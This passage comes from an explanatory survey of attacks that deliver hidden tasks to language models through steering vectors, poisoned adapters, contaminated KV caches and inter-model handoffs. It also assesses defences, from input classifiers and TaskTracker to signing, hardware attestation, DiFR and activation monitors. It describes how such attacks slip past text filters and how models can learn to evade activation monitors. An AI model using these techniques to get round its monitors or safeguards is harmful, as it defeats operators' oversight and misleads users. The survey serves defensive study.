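Checking layers individually gives better results. When the researchers altered 17 of 36 layers, scores fell in exactly those 17. However, they compared each cache with its own unaltered version and averaged over 500 examples, whereas a real receiver would have only the altered cache and general information about normal scores.

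The watermark offers one check that Brito and Baquero's manifest lacks. A cache grows as it passes along a chain of agents, so the first agent's mark should still be there at the end. It was present in all 500 normal runs, but in only three of 500 when the second agent discarded what it had received and started again. A missing mark can therefore expose a compromised agent that ignores its input. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent still passes if it keeps its input, adds a valid mark and then contributes false information.

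The method also requires all agents to share one architecture and all tokens to keep their positions. It does not yet work across mappers, where Baser and colleagues found the most serious problems.

### Use in real products

Many large services already move caches between machines routinely, because they process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard architecture for serving large models, and Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes a production service that works this way. Both groups normally run the same model, with the same training. A manifest could protect these transfers from tampering.

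Handoffs between different models are at a much earlier stage. Baser and colleagues report that the first hosted services for mapped caches are appearing, and that some fit mappers to customers' own data and let customers download the mappers. The experiments described here all used open-weight models in research systems, and none found an attack on a deployed product. Coding assistants already delegate reading to cheaper models, but those models return text, which the main model processes itself.

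## Which defences assume that an attack arrives as text?

Operators mostly defend language models with *prompt-level safeguards*, which act on the text a model receives or on how the model has learned to respond to that text. Each safeguard examines particular data and relies on an assumption about where the attack will appear. That assumption can fail when a hostile task arrives through a vector, an adapter or a cache, even if the safeguard works as its developers intended.

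### Filters on incoming text

An *input classifier* reads a request or a retrieved document before the model does and estimates whether it contains an attack. Classifiers such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard rely on the attack being in the text and being worded differently from ordinary writing.

The assumption about wording is unreliable even for ordinary prompt injection. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences they faced, and the attack had to be an email. The organisers later replayed the emails that had made the assistant use its sending tool. Two versions of a Microsoft text classifier detected 60% and 68% of those from the first round, and 43% and 49% of those from the second. Many of the attacks read like ordinary work email, which often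 contains instructions. A general language model that judged each email detected 99% in the first round and 97% in the second, but it cost much more to run.

That advantage would not help against an attack that does not change the text, because the judge receives the same text as the classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that the victim's input in the HijackKV attack contains no text from the attacker, so a filter that passed it would have classified the text correctly. An attacker can also target the filter itself. Lelle's poisoned adapters turned a language model into an input classifier that let marked attacks through.

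A *perplexity filter* looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A sentence whose tokens each had a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, while a string of unrelated tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, would have a perplexity of 10,000. The filter relies on attacks looking odd, as they often do when a computer has searched for the most effective tokens. It might therefore catch the request a HijackKV attacker uses to contaminate the cache. It would probably miss Zhu and colleagues' attack through saved reasoning, which uses natural sentences. In both attacks, the victim's own request would look normal.

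### Marks, ranks and special training

Other defences let untrusted text through but try to stop the model from obeying it. One of these, *spotlighting*, marks the text. The version in the email contest put delimiters with a random ending around the emails, replaced the spaces with a short random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. At the level where attackers had to extract a figure from another email, 53% of the teams that tried got past spotlighting, compared with 60% for the text classifier. An older model, Phi-3, resisted almost every attack when it had to read many marked emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that it could not process the formatting properly.

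Marking works only if the hostile instruction is inside the marked text and the answering model reads the marks. It could also happen to protect against contaminated caches. Position-independent reuse looks up a passage by its tokens, so replacing the spaces with a new random string would change the tokens and prevent a match. The server would then compute the passage afresh, and the operator would lose the saving from reuse. Delimiters placed only around the passage would not give this protection, because they would leave its tokens unchanged.

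Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The provider's software puts each piece of text in a tagged block, or *role*. Instructions in the system block outrank the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool, such as a web page, as information rather than instructions. This defence assumes that every instruction arrives in a block and that the model's internal states preserve the difference between blocks.

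Some defences go further and train the model to resist prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign, the main model in the web-page handoff, is trained this way and gives untrusted data a separate role. On older tests, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against it. On emails from the contest, 32% succeeded against its 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 58% against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5, both ordinary models of the time. As Baser and colleagues point out, these defences assume that the protected model reads the untrusted data itself, which is why the smaller Meta-SecAlign lost most of its protection across a handoff.

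### How a model represents the source of an instruction

Ranking by source depends on how the model represents roles internally, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five role tags and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from differences the tags caused.

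They then gave the probe real user messages from 200 conversations. When they put tool tags around these messages, the probe should have identified the text as tool output. But the style of the text had more effect than the tag, and in four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probe gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88% and the tool role no more than 20%.

This internal signal also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the words around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's activations looked least like a user's message and 70% when they looked most like one. But the surrounding words might have affected the signal and the agent's behaviour separately, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other.

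A small experiment posted on a research forum in 2026 tested the causal link with steering. The experimenters asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to summarise a web page that contained a planted command in text attributed to a tool. They added a vector that made the command's activations look more like a user's message, and compliance rose from almost zero to nearly 80%. Steering the other way, on a page that attributed the command to the user, brought compliance down to almost zero. The experiment covered one model, with only 50 attempts at each steering strength, and an earlier test with different vectors had found no significant effect.

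The command was still in the text, so this was prompt injection assisted by steering rather than a new task delivered through activations alone. But the result suggests that someone with access to the activations could raise an instruction's rank without changing its tag or wording.

### Refusal training and the screening of stored text

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, whoever sends them, without having to find hostile text in a document. But it assumes that a request produces its usual states in the model, and steering changes those states. Li and colleagues link the changes they measured in jailbreak success to interference with refusal, and Mishra and colleagues found that extra safety training did little against steering. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a steering vector like a software patch and to repeat the safety tests, with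 and without it, whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on.

Passing a cache from one model to another weakens refusal in a similar way. Baser and colleagues tested an old jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in role-play. It succeeded 26% of the time when they sent it directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 55% of the time when a smaller Qwen model read the request and passed its cache to the larger one.

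They also tried to restore the refusals by adding 500 examples of refused requests to the data used to fit the mapper. With an unsafe sender, this lowered the attack success rate from 52% to about 32%. That was still above the 20.5% measured when the larger model read the requests itself, because the mapper continued to pass on the sender's tendency to comply.

Even perfect refusal training would not stop every hidden task, because many appear harmless. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would not necessarily refuse a task such as recommending a brand of coffee machine.

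The remaining defence screens text before the server stores its cache. Zhu and colleagues tested it with Protect AI's prompt-injection detector, which checked each saved response. It flagged only 1% of the poisoned responses, all of them answers to science questions, and none of the poisoned programs. The detector is designed to find instructions, but these responses contain a wrong answer or altered code. It also was not given the discarded reasoning behind the cached states. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the prompt, intermediate reasoning and response together, which would take more computation, but they did not test this.

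### Seven defences against four routes

In the table below, "tested" means someone ran the defence, or a model trained with it, against that route. "Inferred" means the result follows fairly directly from what the defence reads, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't support a confident prediction.

| Defence | Steering | Adapters | Caches | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifiers | Inferred: no hostile text to find | Inferred: a trigger can look harmless | Inferred: the victim's prompt is clean | Inferred: miss altered states, but may catch an instruction on a page |
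| Perplexity filters | Inferred: the prompt looks normal | Inferred: triggers made of common words pass | Inferred: may catch the attacker's request, not the victim's | Inferred: fluent instructions pass |
| Marking of untrusted text | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: random marks in the text would prevent reuse | Inferred: works only if the model that reads the text obeys the marks |
| Ranking by source | Tested in one small experiment: steering overcame it | Unknown | Inferred: no hostile instruction to rank | Inferred: depends on the model that reads the text |
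| Training against injection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: lost most of its effect (Baser and colleagues) |
| Refusal training | Tested: often weakened (Li and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues) | Inferred: other fine-tuning weakens refusals | Unknown | Tested: often weakened (Baser and colleagues) |
| Screening before storage | Inferred: does not examine vectors | Inferred: does not examine weights | Tested: flagged 1% of poisoned responses (Zhu and colleagues) | Unknown |

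Only five of the 28 combinations have been tested directly. The first two rows rest on the simple argument that a filter cannot find hostile words in a prompt that has none. Predictions about trained behaviour are much less certain. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents might also help it resist some changes to its activations, or it might make no difference.

The handoff column combines two situations. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, someone with privileged access changes the states passed between agents, and the run contains no hostile text for a filter to detect. In the web-page attack, the cheaper model reads the instruction as text, so an operator could filter its input or give it the same training as the main model.

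### TaskTracker, a detector that reads activations

A defence can read internal states and still depend on the attack arriving as text. The clearest example is TaskTracker, developed mainly at Microsoft and described in *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024). It is designed to detect *task drift*, which happens when outside text draws a model away from the user's task.

Take the earlier example of the page about tomatoes with a hidden request for a poem. TaskTracker first runs the model on the user's request alone and saves the activation at the last token. It then runs the model on the request together with the page, saves the activation at the last token again, and subtracts:

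d = a(request and page) − a(request)

A linear classifier uses d to estimate whether the page introduced another task. In most of the experiments, the software also wrapped the text in a question about which requests the model was going to carry out, but this wasn't essential. The method doesn't change the model or require it to write anything, so it takes less computation than having another language model judge the page.

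The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by combining questions, paragraphs and planted tasks. They trained the classifier on harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on unfamiliar ones, including jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen poisoned text above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. With the best layers, the score was at least 99% for all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

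They also compared the detector for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 with two text classifiers:

| Detector | Main test set | Harder private test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | not reported | 98.9% |
| Prompt Shields | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 97.4% | 72.8% |

The private set had about 13,000 examples, including long documents, several languages and code. Prompt Shields had already been trained on similar material, so the retrained version of TaskTracker gives the fairer comparison.

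A detector could get such scores by flagging any question in the page, even one addressed to a human reader. To check this, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared planted questions with the same questions worked naturally into clean paragraphs. In a small Phi-3 model, classifiers using early layers scored 58 to 62%, while those using middle and late layers scored about 99%. The later activations evidently differ between a question put to the model and one that merely appears in the text.

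TaskTracker's signal was about as strong when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried the task out. It therefore detects whether the model has registered an instruction, but not whether the attack has succeeded. This may be an advantage for a security filter, because it can flag an attack before the model acts.

Motivated attackers did better against TaskTracker than its laboratory scores would suggest. At one level of the email contest, 44% of the teams that tried got past it, compared with 60% for the text classifier and 32% for the language-model judge. Across all levels, successful teams needed an average of 159 attempts to beat TaskTracker, 89 to beat the text classifier and 506 to beat the judge. When the organisers replayed the first round's attacks at a strict setting, TaskTracker detected 76% with the original Phi-3 model and 95% with a later one.

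According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a probe similar to TaskTracker can score almost perfectly on a standard test and still raise false alarms on clean conversations that resemble attacks. A standard probe for Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of these conversations in applications it had seen during training, while a probe trained by the paper's own method flagged 6%. TaskTracker's test with natural questions partly addresses the concern that it has the same weakness, but its developers say they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

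### What the subtraction removes

TaskTracker looks for a change in the model's activations by subtracting those recorded before it reads outside text from those recorded after. An influence present in both sets can cancel out.

Imagine again that activations have only two numbers. After the user's request the activation is (2, 1), and after a clean page it is (3, 1), so the difference is (1, 0). A page with a hidden instruction gives (3, 5) and a difference of (1, 4), which the classifier has learned to flag. Now suppose someone steers the model by adding (0, 4) to every activation. With the clean page, the two activations become (2, 5) and (3, 5). The second matches the activation after the hidden instruction, but the difference is still (1, 0), as in a normal run.

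In a real model, this cancellation is exact only at the layer where the software adds the vector. Later layers may respond to the vector differently in the two runs and leave a trace. A vector that takes effect only after the page arrives would not cancel either. TaskTracker's developers tested the detector against hostile text but not in these cases, so how well it detects steering is unknown.

An adapter would also be active in both runs. If its trigger is in the user's request, the first activation may already reflect the hidden behaviour. If the trigger is on the page, the difference might reveal it, provided the result resembles the planted tasks in the training data.

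It is harder to predict whether the classifier would detect a contaminated cache. The server would load the altered states between the two measurements, so the difference would include their effect. But in the HijackKV tests the model kept working on the user's question and gave a false answer, and a classifier trained to recognise a second task might not recognise a false fact.

Baser and colleagues tested a handoff using the questions and planted tasks from the TaskTracker dataset, but they didn't run the TaskTracker detector, so their test doesn't show whether the detector works across handoffs. An operator could run the detector in the cheaper model, which processes the web page as text. In the main model, the detector would have to compare the user's request with a converted cache, and conversion errors might make even clean pages look suspicious.

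### Checks on answers and actions

An attack that gets past every prompt-level safeguard still has to produce an answer or an action, and an operator can check both. An *output classifier* checks the model's text before the user sees it, and can flag a harmful answer regardless of whether it came from a typed jailbreak, a steering vector or somebody else's cache.

The attack studies give some indirect evidence that screening a model's answers can work. Baser and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide whether each answer was harmful, and a second judge agreed on nearly every effect they report. These programs detected harmful answers that had come through a handoff, so a similar program could have blocked them. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the studies count an attack as successful only when the classifier detects harm. They don't show how many harmful answers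 the classifier missed or how often it would block harmless ones in daily use.

Output classifiers are less useful when the answer looks harmless. The shopping plugin's recommendations, the softened medical advice after a redirected cache and the wrong answers in HijackKV were all fluent replies to the user's question. A checker would need the right answer to catch them. Programs are easier to check because the operator can test whether they behave as intended.

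Limits on what an agent may do also apply however an attack arrives. Software outside the model can block an email to an unknown address or access to a file that the task doesn't require. Suppose an assistant that summarises parking memos is allowed to read them but not to send messages. A hidden task could make it write a misleading summary, but the assistant could not message the organiser.

In the first round of the email contest, about 7,200 of some 371,000 emails avoided detection and made the assistant call its sending tool. About 3,000 of those calls also had the right content and recipient, an outside address that the organisers had set as the target for every attacker. A rule that allowed messages only to people the user had approved would have stopped these 3,000 calls, even if the instruction had come from an adapter instead of an email.

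Such checks also complement the text-based defences better than another text filter would. When Abdelnabi and colleagues combined all the contest's defences, only 17% of teams succeeded at the level described above, and in the second round nobody beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. Yet every layer of that combination checks for hostile text or a reaction to it, so an attack with a clean prompt could get past them all. A limit on recipients doesn't have that weakness, though someone with full control of the serving machines might remove it unless the operator enforces it on a separate system.

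## Which defences check the internal states themselves?

Other defences examine the numbers a model runs on, such as its weights, activations and caches. An operator can use these defences to check whether the numbers came unaltered from a trusted source and whether they would make the model misbehave.

An operator can test the origin of the numbers exactly, because there is something to compare them with. If the publisher of an adapter announces its hash, users can check that the file they downloaded has the same hash. Changing a single weight from 0.75 to 0.754 produces a completely different hash, and with a function like SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. As with the signed manifests for caches, the check works however the attacker altered the numbers.

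A check for harmful states has no known correct value to compare them with. A detector has to separate normal states from suspicious ones, so it will miss some attacks and flag some harmless states. An attacker who knows where the detector draws the boundary can also stay on the permitted side of it, which is how the filters for unusual caches failed. People may also disagree about what is harmful. A vector that stops a model from refusing requests damages a school's homework tutor, but a safety researcher may add the same vector on purpose.

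Checking that a file is authentic and unaltered doesn't establish whether it is harmful. An attacker can sign a poisoned adapter, which is then authentic but still harmful. A program that rounds a good adapter's weights to save space alters the file, but probably doesn't make it harmful.

### Signed model files

A published hash is useless if the attacker can replace it along with the file, so publishers need to sign it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, then recompute the hashes and compare them with the list.

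A valid signature guarantees that nobody changed the files between the signing and the check. It doesn't guarantee that the model performs well or behaves safely, as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, explains in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Users must first decide whether to trust the signer. Signatures would reveal a backdoor that an attacker added to a popular adapter before republishing it under the original author's name, but not one that the original author put there.

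An adapter also needs the right base model, since the same BA has a different effect on different weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends measuring the adapter and the base model and cryptographically binding them together. Public adapters are often hard to match with a base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked 80 randomly chosen adapters from Hugging Face against two base models, and only six passed. Some of the failures were good adapters for a different version of the same model, so this result is not evidence of tampering.

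Publishers have adopted model signing faster than users have adopted checking the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue. Its NIM server automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but users must verify the signature themselves. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried signing models automatically at upload. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, note that claims about how a developer trained or tested a model are still rarely bound to its files.

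Checking a model need not delay its delivery much. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although a separate pass afterwards can add 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building this check into KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of machines. The check would happen only once, so another program with access to the same storage could still change the files afterwards.

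Many people also run files that the original developer never signed. Volunteers *quantise* models, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that they fit on a personal computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the file. A volunteer could sign the file, but the signature would only show who made it, not that it is a faithful copy of the original.

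Often only a few details needed to reproduce a conversion are missing. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied one setting of the conversion program and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the weights. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. If publishers recorded these details, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare hashes, though a backdoor in the original weights would survive a faithful conversion.

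### Hardware attestation

A signature covers a file, but an insider could load the signed file and then steer the model while it runs. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. A client can compare this hash with the expected one before sending a prompt.

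Recent graphics processors extend the protected area to most of a model's computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists activations and KV caches among the data protected in processor memory, in graphics memory and on the links between them. This protection would stop an insider from swapping part of a cache from outside the protected area. A cache that the server writes to an ordinary disk leaves that area, and would still need a signed manifest or a checksum stored where the intruder can't reach it.

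Attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the approved program itself adds a steering vector, the measurement will still match. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the measurement is useful only to someone who can match it to source code that a person has reviewed. To cover the weights too, the approved program can hash them as it loads them and add the hash to the signed evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that clients can then trust the hash because they have verified the program that computed it.

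*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) presents such a system for adapters. The client checks the server before releasing the prompt, and the adapter's owner checks it before releasing the key that decrypts the adapter. The server then verifies the exact bytes it is about to use. The system rejected altered programs, and its answers to 400 test dialogues were identical to those of an unprotected program. It ran about 0.9% slower than the same model without the service around it. Both ran on an ordinary processor inside the protected environment, so this figure excludes any slowdown from the environment itself.

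Users of this system have to trust Intel's hardware and keys, the firmware, the operating system and the approved program. In the demonstration, the cloud machine reported that its security software was out of date, and the researchers had to accept this to run their experiments. A backdoored adapter would also work as its author intended if both parties had approved it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes another design, in which an untrusted graphics processor calculates attention and software in a protected environment checks the results before using them.

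Several large companies have begun to offer attested services. Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026, using hardware protections from NVIDIA, Intel and Google, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises attestation from at least two independent vendors for the components that could leak user data, so that a flaw in one vendor's system is not enough to expose that data. Cohere added confidential computing to its hosted models in September, according to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026).

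Attested services still handle little of the traffic that outsiders can measure. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they carry at most 0.5% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many model providers. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. Companies mostly advertise these services as protection for customers' data, but the services also protect against tampering.

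### Checking an answer after the fact

A customer can also check whether the promised model would have produced the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a trusted copy of the model. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but a number called the *seed* determines every random choice. If the provider and the customer use the same seed, they should get nearly the same tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest differed because of rounding.

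For each token, the checker calculates

gap = z(expected token) − z(actual token)

Here z is a token's score in the trusted copy after the software adds the random part. Suppose "Paris" scores 9.1 and "Lyon" 8.9. If the provider's answer has "Lyon", the gap is 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it has "parking", with a score of 1.1, the gap is 8, and the provider probably ran something else. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

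The method reliably detected weights rounded to four bits within 300 tokens. It also detected a KV cache stored with eight bits per number instead of 16, but this took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. This suggests that even slight changes to cached states leave traces in the text. In principle, the method is well suited to detecting latent task injection, because the trusted copy computes its states from the visible text alone. A task that came from anywhere else should produce tokens the copy would not have generated. The mismatch would probably be largest where the answer first departs from the request, since the copy also processes the answer so far and may then predict the rest. Karvonen and colleagues tested rounding, wrong settings and software bugs, but not steering vectors or contaminated caches.

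They also tested a version in which the provider sends a compressed copy of its activations. It detected four-bit weights from two tokens, but it offers less protection against a dishonest provider, who could write the answer with a steered model, run the finished text through the unsteered one, and send those activations. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a similar trick against an older method that requests evidence only after the service has answered. The paper's own method makes the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features, which the customer then checks at random points.

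Both versions of DiFR require the model's weights, which customers of a closed service don't have. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes mathematical proofs instead. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule without revealing them. After each answer, it proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation agree with the commitment. If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the proof covers k random parts, the chance of catching at least one wrong part is

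1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Ten samples would miss the problem about 0.1% of the time if half the computation were wrong, but about 90% of the time if only 1% were wrong. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation. By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half the computation or half the tokens are wrong. A vector added at one layer would fall far below that limit. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

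Proofs of this kind require no special hardware, and customers don't have to trust the provider or a chip maker. But generating a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, although checking one takes about a hundredth of a second. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by requesting proofs for only a small random share of requests. A proof also shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to, so a backdoor in the committed weights would go undetected.

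*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) uses a much cheaper test that needs neither weights nor the provider's help. It asks a model for one-word answers to requests like "Name a sound" and compares them with the usual answers of 94 models. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time. Parikh then tested 96 services on OpenRouter for $7.20, and 92 appeared to run the model they advertised. One served Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Another gave answers consistent with the advertised model with reasoning turned off, and the other two were unresolved.

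The test would probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves ordinary answers unchanged. But it is the only one of these methods that the study reports using in a broad audit of commercial services. The proofs for closed models are still prototypes. The DiFR software is available for vLLM but was tried on outside providers only in a small case study.

### Models that report being steered

The remaining methods try to detect harm, or at least interference. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering vectors in their own activations, using vectors for 500 concepts, such as "London". During training, a vector was added about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and the model was taught to report it and name the concept. Other examples contained random vectors or no vector, and the correct answer was that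 nothing had been injected.

They then tested each model on 121 new concepts. In five models, they also used steering to push for a particular wrong answer to factual questions, before and after the training:

| Model | Steering detected, before training | Steering detected, after training | Concept named correctly | Steered to wrong answer, before | Steered to wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
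| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

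None of the trained models reported steering in the clean runs of the main test. But training made all five models in the second test easier to steer, partly because strong steering had often made the untrained models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained model stayed fluent and more often gave the wrong answer that the vector favoured, so some attacks that would have produced gibberish succeeded instead.

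The researchers also found that the signal behind the model's report did not counteract the vector's effect on the answer. The training also harmed the models. Without any steering, Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Gemma's score on school maths fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Using the trained adapter at 90% strength raised that score to only 33.2%, without reducing detection.

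Detection depends on a vector's strength and direction. If activations normally vary by about 2 along some direction, adding 1 is hard to notice and adding 6 is easy. Gemma detected almost no vectors at the weakest settings and over 90% at four times the lowest strength. It also detected vectors computed by another method if they pointed roughly the same way as those from training. When the directions differed more, it detected at most 9% of equally large vectors. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by choosing a direction unlike those used in training. The study doesn't cover vectors optimised for particular behaviours, or hidden tasks from adapters and caches.

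### Monitors that read and correct activations

A separate monitor can read a model's activations without retraining it, as TaskTracker does. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, go further and correct the activations. They first find a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, and a boundary m along it. While the model writes, the monitor measures each token's position ρ along this direction. If ρ is below m, the mirror version of the method replaces it with

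ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 4 and α = 1, a token at 1 moves to 7, its mirror image across the boundary. A token at 3.8 moves only to 4.2, and a token at 5 stays where it is. Because the monitor does not change acceptable tokens, it damaged the model's general abilities less than a fixed vector added everywhere.

The researchers used a system prompt to tell Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its mistakes, then used steering to restore its honesty. The best settings of their three methods raised honesty scores to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with little loss of coherence. Steering along the same direction also restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned. This suggests that a monitor can correct behaviour whatever its cause, but the study did not test attacks that alter the activations directly. An attacker who can alter them might add a vector after the layer where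 the monitor works. Defenders also have to choose which trait the monitor protects, and an honesty monitor may not react to a model that sincerely recommends the attacker's brand.

*Neural Chameleons*, a 2025 study by McGuinness and colleagues cited by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, found that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they have never encountered. Someone who publishes an altered adapter could in principle train it this way. A monitor therefore protects better against accidental side effects, such as those of the JSON vector, than against an attacker who has studied the monitor.

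### Training models to withstand altered activations

Developers can instead try to make changes to the activations harmless. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations while the model learns to behave safely. A related method, circuit breakers, trains the model to disrupt its own computation when its activations begin to resemble those that produce a harmful answer. Herbster and colleagues note that both methods require retraining the model before the threat appears.

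This protection can be narrow. Mishra and colleagues tested a model with latent adversarial training that resisted their text attack but not steering, so the disturbances used in training had evidently not prepared it for the steering vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly while being steered, but they did not test this and don't know whether it would interfere with detection.

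### Safeguards for open weights

None of these checks can restrain the owner of a downloaded model, who can skip the signature check, switch off the monitor and run the model on ordinary hardware. The owner can also remove the refusal direction without training. Signatures still protect owners from other people, but any protection against the owner has to be part of the weights and survive attempts to change them.

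One approach trains a finished model to refuse certain requests or forget certain information in a way that resists later fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the test could break safeguards of this kind that had looked durable. Anyone with the weights can keep trying new variations, so surviving a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard is durable.

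Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. They lost none of their other measured abilities.

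This fits the evidence from function vectors, which select abilities a model already has. Steering can remove a refusal, but it can't easily supply facts the model never learned. The protection is weaker when the prompt supplies those facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information that appeared there, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works only for knowledge that a model can do without. A model that never learned to write recommendations or send messages would be safe from many hidden tasks, but it would be too limited for most users.
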